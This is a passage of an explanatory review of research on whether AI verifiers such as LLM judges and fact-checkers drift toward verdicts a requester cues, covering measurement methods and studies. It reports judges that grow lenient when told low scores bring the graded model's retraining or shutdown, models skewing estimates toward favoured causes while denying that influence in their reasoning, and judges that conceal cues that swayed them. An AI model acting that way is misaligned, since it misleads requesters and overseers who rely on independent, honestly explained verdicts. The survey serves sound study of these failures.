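# Whether AI verifiers drift toward the verdict the requester wants

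## What drift is and how it is measured

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now often grade answers, label claims true or false, look for bugs in code and decide whether another AI system finished its job. A language model doing this kind of checking is a verifier, and the person or program that asks it for a verdict is the requester. The request often contains a cue, which is some words or a number showing which verdict the requester wants, believes or already has, without pointing to anything in the material that would support it. Drift is the change in a verifier's verdicts toward the cued verdict while the material stays the same.

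People ask for a verdict because they want a check that doesn't depend on their own opinion. When a verifier drifts, its verdict partly reflects that opinion but still looks independent.

### Verifiers and the requests that reach them

The most common verifier is the large language model (LLM) judge, which reads and assesses a text without using any tools. Its output is usually a score, a choice between two answers, a ranking, a pick from several options, or a written critique (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*). In commercial systems, LLM judges also filter content, settle disagreements between AI agents, and decide whether to send a draft back for another revision (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026, *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*).

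Fact-checking models take a claim, sometimes with documents to compare it against, and return true or false. AI code reviewers read a pull request (a proposed change to a program, with its author's description) and report bugs or security holes. An agent judge receives the full record of what another AI agent did, and can also run code, query databases or open files before it gives a verdict.

A requester's preference can enter at any of these points. A user types it into the prompt, or a programmer writes in the pull-request description that the change is secure. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) points out that agent judges often receive a note from an earlier human reviewer, a label from a cheaper first-pass model, or a rubric written with a particular failure in mind. Sometimes nobody meant to express a preference. In a revision loop, for example, the score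 from the last round can stay in the text that the next judge reads. Kapetanovic and colleagues reproduced this with a metadata block containing only an attempt number and a prior score.

(A graded answer can also plead its own case, for instance by announcing that every test passed. That persuasion comes from the candidate and not from the requester, and it is a separate problem.)

### Four kinds of cue

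Experiments on drift often mix cues that call for different responses from a verifier. A wish expresses only a preference about the outcome, such as "I hope this passes." A belief is an opinion about the material, such as "I think this is right." An earlier verdict reports that someone has already judged the work, perhaps that an expert failed it. A consequence describes what will follow from the verdict, such as retraining after a low score.

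In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024) asked five AI assistants to comment on arguments, poems and maths solutions, and added something close to a wish, such as "I really like the argument" or "I really dislike the argument". In another experiment they added a belief to factual questions, saying that the user thought a particular answer was correct but was really not sure. Brown and colleagues used an earlier verdict, adding a sentence that said a domain expert had pre-screened the agent's work and found some requirements unmet. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) wrote consequences into the judge's instructions. Depending on the version, low scores would cause the evaluated model to be retrained or permanently shut down, or high scores would lead to its deployment to millions of users.

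Only a stated wish conveys the requester's preference and nothing else. Someone's hope that a proof is correct has no bearing on whether it is. Even "I really like the argument" is weak evidence of quality if it comes from a competent reader. A stated consequence also carries no information about the material, but the verifier has to guess which verdict the requester would prefer, and an unsure verifier might reasonably want more evidence before giving a verdict with serious consequences.

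Beliefs and earlier verdicts are harder to classify, because they can carry information. Suppose a judge reads a solution and puts the odds that it is right at 9 to 1. The judge then learns that a reviewer failed the solution. The reviewer is correct four times in five and makes mistakes independently of the judge. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, multiplies the odds by the chance of a fail if the solution is right (0.2) divided by the chance of a fail if it is wrong (0.8). The odds drop to 2.25 to 1, so the probability falls from 90% to about 69%. The judge should become less confident but still pass the solution. If the judge had started below 80%, switching to a fail would have been reasonable.

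Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that a model should weigh a claim by the credibility of its source, the strength of the evidence and what the model already knows. On their account, whether a revision is reasonable depends on the support available at the time, not on whether the new answer turns out to be correct, since credible evidence can point to a wrong answer and an unsupported assertion can happen to be true.

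This makes experiments that use earlier verdicts harder to interpret. Kapetanovic and colleagues drew their prior scores at random, so the scores carried no information about the texts, but nothing in the judges' input revealed this. Random assignment shows that the metadata changed the judges' verdicts, but it can't show by itself that the change was unreasonable. This problem doesn't arise when the judges are given only the requester's wish, because a wish doesn't justify any change in the verdict.

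### Drift and sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to favour what the user believes or wants over what is accurate. Sharma and colleagues describe it as seeking human approval in unwanted ways. They attribute it partly to training assistants on human ratings, because raters tend to prefer answers that match their own views.

The meaning of "sycophancy" has since broadened. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* and found the word applied to agreement with false claims, flattery and softened criticism, among other things. Google's Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model tested on one benchmark and the least on another. Ye and colleagues define sycophancy as a pattern in a model's output and assume nothing about motive, since most experiments can't observe intent.

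*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) offers a more usable definition for verifiers. It requires that the user gives a cue, the model shifts toward it, and the shift compromises accuracy, independent reasoning or appropriate correction. The third condition is met if a knowledgeable, honest adviser would have said something materially different. Katherine Atwell and colleagues, as summarised by Ye and colleagues, quantify the same idea with a Bayesian definition, in which sycophancy is the part of the shift that exceeds the shift a rational agent would make on the same evidence.

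Drift covers only the shift, which makes it easier to measure. Drift toward a user's bare wish is sycophancy on more or less any of these definitions. Drift toward an expert's verdict could be sensible updating, or too much trust in authority with no user to please. (Attributing the same claim to the user and then to a third party helps to tell these apart.)

### The measures

The basic measure compares the verifier with itself. The uncued control is the same verifier judging the same material without the cue:

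drift = P(wanted verdict, with the cue) − P(wanted verdict, without the cue)

For judges that give scores, the mean score replaces the probability. Drift toward passing the material is called leniency, and drift toward failing it is called severity.

Some experiments compare two opposite cues with each other:

two-sided contrast = P(pass, when the cue favours a pass) − P(pass, when the cue favours a fail)

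Sharma and colleagues use a version of this for written feedback. They measure how often the feedback is more positive than the baseline when the user likes the text, then subtract how often it is more positive when the user dislikes the text. Subtracting cancels any effect the two cues share, such as the effect of an extra sentence. It also combines leniency and severity into one number, so a judge that drifts in only one direction can get the same score as a judge that drifts in both.

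Neither measure shows whether the verdicts got better or worse. Where the right answer is known, two more rates do:

harmful flip rate = verdicts the cue turns from right to wrong ÷ verdicts that were right without it

helpful flip rate = verdicts the cue turns from wrong to right ÷ verdicts that were wrong without it

In a hypothetical test, a judge sees 100 solutions, 50 of them right, once with no cue and once with a note that the requester hopes for a pass. No verdict changes from pass to fail.

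| | Without the cue | With the cue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right solutions passed (of 50) | 45 | 48 |
| Wrong solutions passed (of 50) | 10 | 20 |
| Pass rate | 55% | 68% |
| Accuracy | 85% | 78% |

The cue changed 13 of the judge's 100 verdicts, a drift of 13 percentage points. Without the cue, the judge was right 85 times (45 correct passes and 40 correct fails). The cue made 10 of those verdicts wrong, for a harmful flip rate of 10 in 85, or about 12%. It corrected 3 of the 15 wrong verdicts, for a helpful flip rate of 20%.

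The helpful rate is the higher of the two, and yet accuracy falls by seven points. This isn't a paradox: the judge had far more right verdicts to lose than wrong ones to repair. If *a* is the accuracy without the cue, then

change in accuracy = (1 − *a*) × helpful flip rate − *a* × harmful flip rate

At 85% accuracy, the helpful rate would have to be more than five and a half times the harmful rate for the cue to raise accuracy. A comparison of the two rates alone is therefore easy to misread, and it becomes more misleading as the judge's accuracy increases.

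The harmful flip rate also depends on which verdicts are counted in the denominator. Of the 85 right verdicts, 45 were already passes, which a cue in favour of passing could not overturn. The cue overturned 10 of the 40 correct fails, so the harmful flip rate is 12% of all right verdicts, or 25% of those that could flip. Brown and colleagues avoid diluting the rate by always pointing the cue away from the judge's own uncued verdict, so that every item can flip.

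The two rates can also respond differently to pressure. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) measured them separately for models that see other models' answers. It found that, compared with a baseline in which the peers disagreed, unanimous wrong peers increased harmful revisions much more than unanimous right peers increased helpful ones.

### Random change and other false alarms

A verifier can give different verdicts on identical requests. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times each on identical inputs at temperature zero, which is meant to remove randomness from a model's choice of words. The average share of run pairs that disagreed on an item ranged from 0.13% to 9.7%, depending on the judge and benchmark. For the main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the average was about 40% on items where its verdict varied at all. Repeated runs disagree more at higher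 temperatures. Earlier studies summarised in *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found agreement between runs above 95% at temperature zero and as low as 70% at temperature one.

Random changes in both directions tend to cancel in the drift formula but not in flip rates. If a judge passes a correct solution on 80% of runs, with or without a cue, then after an uncued pass the cued run will still give a fail one time in five. An experiment with one run per condition would therefore record a 20% harmful flip rate for a judge with no drift. Taking the majority of three runs in each condition, as Brown and colleagues do, lowers this to about 10%. Because their cue always opposes the uncued verdict, every random change also looks like movement toward the cue. This probably inflates their results only a little, since their main judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave different verdicts on only 3.57% of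 run pairs in one of Ayyagari's tests, though on a different task.

The cleaner solution is to run the uncued condition again and subtract its flip rate. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replay a conversation in which a model has already answered, add one line of pushback and ask again. Their control omits only that line. For each item, they calculate how often the answer changes with pushback and subtract how often it changes in the control, then average the differences across items. Even without pushback, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its answer in up to 26% of replays on some of the longer arithmetic problems. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs per judge, with a confidence interval on the flip rate.

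A paired test also helps separate drift from noise. Gupta and colleagues use McNemar's test, which ignores the verdicts that stayed the same and checks whether the changes favour one direction more than chance would explain. In the worked example, all 13 changes go toward a pass. If each change were equally likely to go either way, all 13 would go the same way about once in 4,000 tries.

Repeated calls on the same text reveal little about how a judge would treat a new one. Kapetanovic and colleagues called each model 100 times for every combination of text, condition and temperature, and collected 185,271 usable scores, but these covered just 20 texts. They rightly base their uncertainty estimates on the 20 texts. Averaging repeated scores also doesn't correct a judge that is consistently too harsh or too generous, as *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found for essay scoring. *OSReward* (2026)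 tested judges of computer-use agents and found that every judge's main error was accepting incomplete tasks. This is baseline leniency, not drift, and only comparison with the uncued control can distinguish the two.

Changing a prompt can change a model's scores even when the prompt expresses no preference. When Li, Dou and colleagues listed the levels of a scoring rubric from 5 down to 1 instead of from 1 up to 5, GPT-4o changed about 24% of its scores on one benchmark. An experiment on drift therefore needs a placebo, a neutral line of similar length, alongside the condition with no line. *Towards a Science of Evals for Sycophancy* (andrejfsantos, 2025) shows how an experiment without one can overstate sycophancy. Adding a user's wrong opinion to science questions cut a small model's accuracy by 34 points, from 75% to 41%. An unfinished sentence that named no answer accounted for 1 of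 those points. Mentioning the wrong answer's label in an unrelated story accounted for another 12, after allowing for the disruption the story itself caused. That leaves about 22 points for sycophancy. The exact split is uncertain because the experiment tested only one model, with 7 billion parameters, and the subtraction assumes that the effects simply add up.

The amount of drift measured depends on which items are tested, even in a well-controlled experiment. Borderline cases will show much more drift than easy ones with the same model and cue. Huang and Zhang estimated each model's uncertainty about a set of moral questions by asking every question 21 times. A user's fairly confident contrary opinion moved answers about 40 points more on questions where the model's own answers were split than on questions where all 21 agreed. Claude Sonnet 5's answers moved 25.5 points over the whole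 set and 91.7 points on the ten questions where its uncertainty was highest.

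## Graders who know what the requester wants or what a low score will cause

Few experiments tell a verifier only what the requester wants. The closest ones ask a model to comment on a text the user likes, settle a bet the user wants to win, or judge a dispute in which the user is a party. One experiment mentions no preferences, only what will happen after the verdict. Verdicts shifted in all of them, though by very different amounts and not always in the user's favour.

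### Feedback on work the user likes

Much of this research starts from a feedback experiment that Sharma and colleagues first released in 2023. They asked five assistants (Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA 2) to comment on maths solutions, arguments and poems. In some requests the user said they liked or disliked the text, and in others they said they had or hadn't written it. GPT-4 then compared each comment with one the same assistant had given without any hint of the user's opinion, and picked the more positive of the two.

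All five assistants were more positive about texts the user liked or had written, and more negative about texts the user disliked. The pattern held for maths solutions as well as poems, so it wasn't confined to matters of taste.

In one example, the argument was that the sun looks white from space because its light mixes all the visible colours, which is correct. When the user liked the argument, Claude 2 called it strong and its main premise accurate. When the user disliked it, Claude 2 called the premise flawed and falsely claimed that sunlight isn't a true mix of visible wavelengths.

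The experiment establishes the direction of the drift in five models that are now old, but it can't show how many passes or fails would have changed. The score counts how often a comment became more positive, not by how much, and a comment can become warmer without its overall assessment changing. The assistants wrote at temperature 1, where wording varies from run to run, so even with no cue, a second comment should be more positive about half the time, and only the difference from 50% reflects the cue.

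Later experiments often told models what the user believed instead of what the user liked. A belief, unlike a wish, can count as weak evidence about the right answer. In *Check My Work?* (2025), models' accuracy fell by up to 15% when a student mentioned a wrong answer and rose by up to 14.7% when the student mentioned the right one. Both extremes came from GPT-4.1-nano, a very small model.

### A bet the user wants to win

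A bet between the user and a friend avoids this problem. They state opposite beliefs, so the user's claim carries no more information than the friend's, unless users are generally better informed than their friends. The main difference is that the user is asking and presumably wants to win.

Ben Natan and Tsur (2026), in *Not Your Typical Sycophant*, wrote bets of this kind from 100 questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. Each question came with a right answer and a tempting wrong one. The prompt described a bet between the user and a friend, gave both claims and asked who wins. The user held the right answer in half the prompts and spoke first in half of them. With 50 repeats of every prompt, each model gave 20,000 verdicts.

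A judge that ignores who is asking should award the user half of the bets. It may get some questions wrong, but its mistakes should hurt the user and the friend equally. The shares below are averages of the results that Ben Natan and Tsur report for each version of the prompt. (They name the Google model as Gemini 2.5 Pro in one place and Gemini 2.5 Flash in another.)

| Judge | User wins when quoted first | User wins when quoted last | Average |
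| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 42% | 44% | 43% |
| Mistral Large | 43% | 48% | 45% |
| GPT-4o | 51% | 55% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 51% | 61% | 56% |

GPT-4o and Gemini favoured the user, while Claude and Mistral over-compensated and favoured the friend. Claude and Gemini made a similar number of mistakes overall. Claude wrongly ruled against the user in about 17% of the bets where the user was right, and wrongly ruled for the user in only 3% of those where the user was wrong. For Gemini the figures were 6% and 18%.

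The order of the claims complicates this, because all four models were more likely to side with whoever spoke last. Gemini awarded the user 51% of the bets when the user spoke first, which is close to no bias, and 61% when the user spoke last. An experiment that used only one order could have reported either almost no sycophancy in Gemini or a lot of it. When the bet was between two of the user's friends, Gemini and Mistral still favoured the one who spoke second, which confirmed that order alone affects their verdicts. Claude and GPT-4o showed no significant preference.

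Simply adding the two biases can explain the figures, without the amplification that Ben Natan and Tsur describe when the user speaks last. Suppose Gemini leans about 6 points toward the user and, separately, about 5 points toward the last speaker. Starting from 50%, that gives 61% when the user speaks last and 51% when the user speaks first, which matches the results. Because the design balances the two orders, the order effect cancels in the final column of the table, leaving the lean toward or away from the user.

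Claude and Mistral stopped over-compensating against the user when nobody stood to lose. In two tests, the prompt gave only one person's answer, and the user asked either "Am I right?" or "Is my friend right?" Ben Natan and Tsur call the earlier behaviour "moral remorse" and suspect that human raters rewarded fairness during training, though they didn't test this. A simpler possibility is that the word "bet" signals a contest that calls for a neutral referee. Either way, a model's drift on "Am I right?" is a poor predictor of how it will settle a dispute.

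The significance tests in this study probably overstate the significance of the results. They treat 20,000 verdicts as independent, but the verdicts come from 100 questions that each model answered repeatedly at temperature zero. The gaps for Claude and Gemini are still large enough to take seriously, but GPT-4o's 3-point lean is less certain.

### A judge who hears what a low score will cause

Gupta and colleagues told their judges about a consequence for the model that had supposedly written the answers, without stating a preferred verdict. They collected 1,520 answers and kept them fixed. The questions came from HarmBench and WildGuard, which test how models handle harmful requests, and from MT-Bench, a set of general questions. Some answers were safe and helpful, some borderline, some refusals and some plainly harmful. One borderline answer explained which household chemicals react to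 give off dangerous vapour but left out the safety advice.

The three judges were Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering. Each labelled every answer safe or unsafe under four system prompts, for a total of 18,240 judgments. The control prompt described the judge only as a helpful AI assistant. The other three each added one of the consequences described earlier: retraining after low scores, permanent shutdown after low scores, or deployment after high scores.

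The borderline answers to HarmBench questions moved the most consistently. This is the share that each judge labelled unsafe:

| Judge | No consequence | Retraining | Shutdown | Deployment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B) | 33.1% | 26.0% | 30.8% | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 31.3% |

In the headline result, DeepSeek-R1's warning rate fell 9.8 percentage points, from 33.1% to 23.3%, a relative drop of 30%. In a set of 150 answers, that is about 35 warnings instead of 50. This figure comes from the deployment prompt, although the abstract links it to the threats of retraining and shutdown. The largest drop under a threat in the same table is 7.1 points. Across all the HarmBench and WildGuard answers, the average shift was about 3 points toward leniency.

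Some of this leniency made the verdicts more accurate. Qwen had wrongly labelled 10% of the safe HarmBench answers as unsafe, and mentioning any of the three consequences lowered that to 7.3%. But its detection rate on the plainly harmful answers fell from 96% to 92% under the shutdown and deployment prompts. The judges seem to have become more reluctant to label anything unsafe, which reduces both false alarms and correct detections.

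None of the prompts indicated that the requester wanted leniency. Two described the task as safety monitoring or a critical safety audit, so the requester presumably wanted to catch unsafe answers, and a judge trying to please them had no obvious reason to become more lenient. One explanation is that the judge avoids verdicts that harm the model it is grading, which benefits that model rather than the requester.

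The deployment result fits that explanation too. Retraining and shutdown are penalties for the graded model and deployment is a reward, so a judge that favours the model would be lenient in all three cases. Gupta and colleagues expected the prospect of millions of users to make judges stricter and called the leniency a paradox, but that is a paradox only if judges mainly weigh the effect on the public.

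Another possible explanation is that any official-sounding paragraph would have made these judges a little more lenient. Each of the three longer prompts added a block headed "IMPORTANT CONTEXT" to an otherwise bare instruction, and the experiment had no placebo. Opposite consequences moved verdicts the same way, which makes this explanation more plausible because it suggests that the content of the consequence mattered less than its presence. Adding a neutral paragraph of the same length, for example about how the scores are stored, would have been an easy way to test this.

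The evidence for a general lean toward leniency is also somewhat weaker than it looks. Gupta and colleagues report that 58 of 72 comparisons on the two safety benchmarks were lenient, but they include comparisons in which nothing changed. Their appendix lists 46 shifts toward leniency, 16 toward strictness and 10 of zero. Most of the shifts are still toward leniency, but the three consequence prompts share one control run, so a control run that happened to be unusually strict would make all three comparisons look lenient.

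On MT-Bench, some verdicts became much harsher when the judge was told that low scores had consequences. DeepSeek-V3 labelled 55% of the refusals unsafe when told of no consequence and 66% when told that low scores would lead to shutdown. The refused questions were ordinary ones, so the judge may have been marking the refusals down as unhelpful, but the result doesn't fit a simple rule that stakes make judges lenient.

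### The speaker called "Me"

Requesters often ask for a verdict on a dispute they took part in. Farzi, Dietz and Carton reproduced this in *Sycophancy Negatively Affects LLM-as-a-Judge in Conflict Evaluation*. They took arguments between Wikipedia editors that ended in a personal attack and replaced one editor's username with "Me", leaving the words of the argument unchanged. Four judges then decided whether an attack had happened, who had made it, and whose behaviour was more problematic.

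With usernames throughout, the judges blamed the attacker in 66.7% of cases. This fell to 58.5% when the attacker was labelled "Me" and rose to 70.5% when someone else was "Me". Accuracy in naming the attacker fell less, from 78.5% to 72.0%, when the attacker was "Me". Detection of an attack hardly changed (75.8% against 75.0%). The label had the largest effect on the question of blame, which left the most room for interpretation.

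The individual models differed widely from those averages. When the attacker became "Me", the blame rate fell by 19.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 18.2 for Qwen2.5-7B, but by only 3.1 for Mistral-7B and 2.1 for gpt-4.1-mini. Two small models produced most of the effect. These results don't show larger judges are unaffected, because the size of gpt-4.1-mini isn't public, and Mistral-7B's blame rate changed little even though the model is as small as the two with the largest drops.

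Farzi and colleagues also report the share of right verdicts that the label made wrong, which is the harmful flip rate. For blame it was 26.8%, rising to 40.6% when they removed the final attack from the transcript. These figures include a lot of random change, because the three open models answered at temperature 0.7. When the judges were asked whether an attack had happened, again with the attack removed, the average moved by only 0.2 points, but 17.1% of the right verdicts flipped. It is also odd to call a verdict right when the judge can't see the attack that makes it right. The drop in the average blame rate is the better measure.

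When an innocent speaker was "Me", the judges seemed to become more accurate. Farzi and colleagues traced this to the judges' avoidance of blaming "Me", which in a two-person conversation leaves only the attacker to choose. Better judgement should also have helped in larger groups, but with the attack visible, the improvement in naming the attacker was 13.1 points with two speakers and had disappeared by six.

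The label "Me" might cause part of the effect. It was also one of the answer options, so a judge could blame the user only by replying "Me", which reads like the judge admitting fault. The comparison with usernames doesn't show how much of the effect comes from this awkward wording and how much from favoring the user. Options such as "the first speaker" and "the second speaker" would have avoided the problem.

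*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) scored ten current models on how far their replies validated a user who described one side of a conflict. Claude Sonnet 4.6 validated the user least, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM 5.1 and Doubao Seed 1.8 were among the most validating. The models validated users more in personal conflicts than in conflicts at work. Validation is a looser measure than a changed verdict, because a user who was in the right deserves some validation.

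### The user's wishes or the model's own values

An AI judge could favour an outcome because the requester wants it, or because training has given the judge its own preference. Both explanations predict the same drift when the requester and the judge favour the same outcome. The remedies differ, because hiding the requester's opinion won't remove a bias that comes from the judge's own preference.

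Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) studied the second possibility in *Value Leakage*, using what they call the donation bet. They asked models to estimate quantities that nobody knows exactly, such as the number of black spots on all living giraffes. The user said that an estimate above some threshold would send money to a good cause, and one below it to a bad cause. Another version swapped the causes. In both versions, the user asked for the most accurate estimate.

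The threshold was the median of the model's own estimates without the bet, so a model that ignored the bet would land on the good side half the time. If the bet pushes a share *b* of the answers to the good side, and the rest split evenly, then

share on the good side = *b* + (1 − *b*) ÷ 2

and therefore *b* = 2 × (share on the good side) − 1. This is the bias score that Betley and colleagues use. It was about 0.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which means that around 90% of their estimates favoured the good cause. For GPT-5.6 it was 0.16, or 58%. These are much larger effects than most of those above, and in much newer models. But there was no firm answer to hold the estimates in place, and Betley and colleagues caution against ranking models by these scores, partly because they developed the tests mainly on Claude.

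In one run, the good cause would receive the money if the estimate stayed at or below 40 million spots. Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning started with an estimate of 54 million. It then lowered its assumption about the number of spots per giraffe and reached 48 million, which it described as its honest answer regardless of the framing. It went on to 41 million and finally 36 million. Each assumption was defensible, but the model stopped revising once the estimate was below the threshold.

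The original bet can't separate the two explanations, because a user who donates to charity presumably prefers the good cause as well. This inference about the user appeared in one Qwen model's reasoning. Betley and colleagues therefore tried other versions of the bet on GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Claude models, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. In one version, V5, the estimate decides only whether the user or the friend chooses the charity. Neither outcome is morally better, so a bias toward letting the user choose would be sycophancy.

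Both Claude models were significantly biased toward the user in V5, though less than in the original bet. Gemini's bias was much weaker and only marginally significant, and GPT-5.5 had none. This suggests that the outcome mattered far more than the user did for Gemini, which was among the most biased models in the original bet, while both seem to matter for Claude.

In other versions, the bias seems to reflect values that the user never expressed. When the bet named two real charities, the Claude models favoured Doctors Without Borders over Greenpeace, and UNICEF over the Red Cross. The user had stated no favourite, so a wish to please the user can't easily explain this. The cause is less clear in the version where one outcome was that the user and the friend had to run 200 metres naked. All four models showed their highest or near-highest bias there, but they could have been steering away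 from that outcome for the user's sake or because they disapproved of it.

V5, a small test with 180 answers per model, sets the user against a friend, as do the bets in Ben Natan and Tsur. Claude Sonnet 3.7 leaned toward the friend, and the two later Claude Opus models leaned toward the user. The difference might come from the newer models or from the task, because siding with the user over a factual claim means telling the friend something false, while nudging an uncertain estimate only loses the friend the choice of a charity. Running the same models on both tasks would show which explanation is right.

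Betley and colleagues also found that agents' values directly affected their grades. They gave coding agents a spreadsheet of answers labelled as the work of different models, though one model had written them all. Every agent they tested gave higher scores to answers credited to more capable models, which is at least a reasonable guess about quality. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also scored answers credited to Claude Opus 3 above those credited to GPT-4o, and OpenAI's Codex did the reverse on one of two datasets. Telling the agents to rate fairly removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex.

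This gives some support to the idea that the judges in the stakes experiment were favouring the graded model, though the support is indirect because those judges came from Qwen and DeepSeek and the prompts didn't name the model whose future was at risk. A direct test would vary whether the requester hopes for a low or high score and keep the consequence the same.

### How often judges mention the cue

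If judges reported what had influenced them, a requester could discount the affected verdicts. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) measured how often judges do so. Six judges compared pairs of answers to factual questions and pairs of short creative texts, and briefly explained each choice. Each text had an invented label describing its author (such as expert or language model, educated or uneducated) or its date (such as 1950 or 2025). Swapping the labels between the two texts showed whether a judge was following the label or the text.

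The judges mentioned the label in about 10% of their reasons for factual answers and 2% for creative writing. Yet swapping the labels moved their choices slightly more for creative texts, by about 23 points on average, compared with 18 for factual answers. Claude 3 Haiku's choices between creative texts moved 71 points toward the one labelled as recent, though it never mentioned the date in its reasons. GPT-4o's choices between factual answers moved 30 points toward the one labelled as recent, and it never mentioned the date either.

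The averages somewhat overstate how much the judges concealed. They include labels for gender and ethnicity, which had little consistent effect on the verdicts, so a judge that didn't mention them was usually explaining its verdict accurately. The prompt also asked for only a brief explanation of why one response was better, which left little room to mention the date. These six judges are older models, and the cues they saw were facts about authorship rather than what the requester wanted.

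Frequent mentions of a label didn't mean the stated reasons were accurate either. On factual answers, Qwen3-235B referred to the author's education in 76% of its reasons, and education did affect its choices. It also referred to ethnicity in 46%, but swapping the ethnicity labels moved its choices by only 3 points. A requester who discarded every verdict that mentioned a label would lose many sound verdicts and keep many that the label had changed.

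Gupta and colleagues checked whether DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the stakes in its reasoning, which comes before the verdict and is longer than a one-line reason. They searched 4,560 judgments for words connected with the stakes and found none. They conclude that a human or automated monitor cannot detect the influence. A keyword search could easily miss a paraphrase, and they partly concede this by calling their measure a lower bound.

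The zero is also suspicious because the search terms included "consequence", "production" and "permanently", which ought to turn up occasionally in thousands of discussions of dangerous chemicals and other harms, whether or not the judge was thinking about retraining. The search or the saved reasoning may have been faulty. DeepSeek-R1's results for MT-Bench also cover only about 10 of the 80 answers in each category. These problems weaken the claim that the shift in verdicts is invisible, but they don't affect the evidence that verdicts shifted, which doesn't rely on the search.

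Betley and colleagues used another model rather than keywords to judge whether the reasoning, with all numbers removed, admitted, mentioned, omitted or denied the bet's influence. They then compared the count in each category with the number of biased answers implied by the overall results. To be fair to the models, they assumed, where the counts allowed, that the biased answers were the ones whose reasoning was most open about the bet.

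Even so, many of Claude's biased estimates must have come from runs in which it denied any influence in its reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6, by contrast, often stated in their reasoning that they were aiming for the good cause. Other failures are easier to spot, as when an agent judge writes down the right conclusion and then reverses it. A requester who reads only the final reply has much less evidence of bias. In the donation bet, final replies almost never mentioned an influence, even those from models that had admitted it in their reasoning.

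## Fact-checkers told what the user believes

People who ask for a fact-check often already have an opinion. Research summarised in *Fact-check?* (2026) counted 1,555,275 English-language fact-checking requests to Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, and to the AI search engine Perplexity between February and September 2025. Most of these requests seem to come from users who doubt the post they ask about. A verifier whose verdict shifts toward that doubt might be deferring to the user or learning from them.

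### The same belief from the user and from a stranger

In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2026) try to separate deference from learning by attributing the same opinion to different people. In the first version of each problem, a model reads a situation and one piece of evidence, then estimates the probability of an outcome. The second version adds that a third party, identified only by a common first name, believes in that outcome because of the evidence. The last version replaces the name with "I". Neither believer has any credentials, so a model that treats opinions purely as information should change its estimate about equally for both. Atwell and colleagues count any extra change for "I" as sycophancy.

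The problems ask how a conversation will end, whether an action is moral, or whether a behaviour is socially acceptable. These aren't factual claims, and some have no agreed answer, so the experiment checks the model's estimates against each other instead of against the truth. The model states how likely the outcome X is before the evidence E, and how likely E would be if X were true and if X were false. Bayes' rule then gives the estimate that would be consistent with those answers:

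P(X given E) = P(E given X) × P(X) ÷ [P(E given X) × P(X) + P(E given not X) × P(not X)]

Suppose a model gives a negotiation a 40% chance of ending in a deal, then learns that both sides are willing to compromise. It expects such willingness in 60% of negotiations that succeed and 20% of those that fail. By Bayes' rule, the estimate consistent with these numbers is (0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6), or about 67%. If the model answers 70%, it is 3 points too high. If the user saying "I believe there will be a deal" raises the answer to 80%, the error grows to 13 points.

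Atwell and colleagues report shifts in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability divided by its complement. Going from 70% to 80% is a shift of 0.54. These are the shifts when each model gave a single direct estimate:

| Model | Third party's belief | User's belief | Extra shift for the user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | −0.04 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | −0.08 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
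| Mistral (7B) | 0.26 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.07 |

(The published columns don't add up exactly.)

On average, the extra shift for the user is more than three times the shift for the third party. But that average depends heavily on the two Llama models, which are very small and shifted toward the user's belief but not the third party's. GPT-4o-mini shifted about four-fifths as far for a third party as for the user. The extra shift for the user was statistically significant in every model, but in GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 it would move an estimate of 50% by less than two percentage points. Atwell and colleagues call their result definitive proof that users have an outsized influence, but that claim is too strong for these two models.

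The size and direction of the shift also depend on how the experimenter asks for the estimate. Averaging five sampled answers cut the smallest Llama's total shift from 1.16 to 0.51. When asked how many times out of ten it would predict the outcome, the same model moved 0.80 away from the user's belief.

The user and third-party prompts differ only in the name, so they can be compared directly. The prompt with no belief is harder to compare with them because it presents the evidence as something "we know", while they mention it only as somebody's reason for a belief. Their wording may have weakened the evidence and hidden part of the third party's influence.

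BASIL also can't determine how much of the movement was reasonable, because its ideal estimate gives the user's opinion no weight. In the negotiation example, suppose people who express such beliefs are right seven times in ten. The odds of a deal would then rise from 2:1 to 14:3, or 82%, making the model's 80% almost exactly right. Testing this would have required asking the model how reliable it thought the user was.

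In BASIL, telling a model what the user believed increased its error where its estimate was already too high, and usually reduced it where the estimate was too low. This is close to a matter of arithmetic, since an estimate above the ideal can only get worse if it rises further. Across all the single direct estimates, only the two Llama models became significantly less consistent.

### Claims from more credible sources

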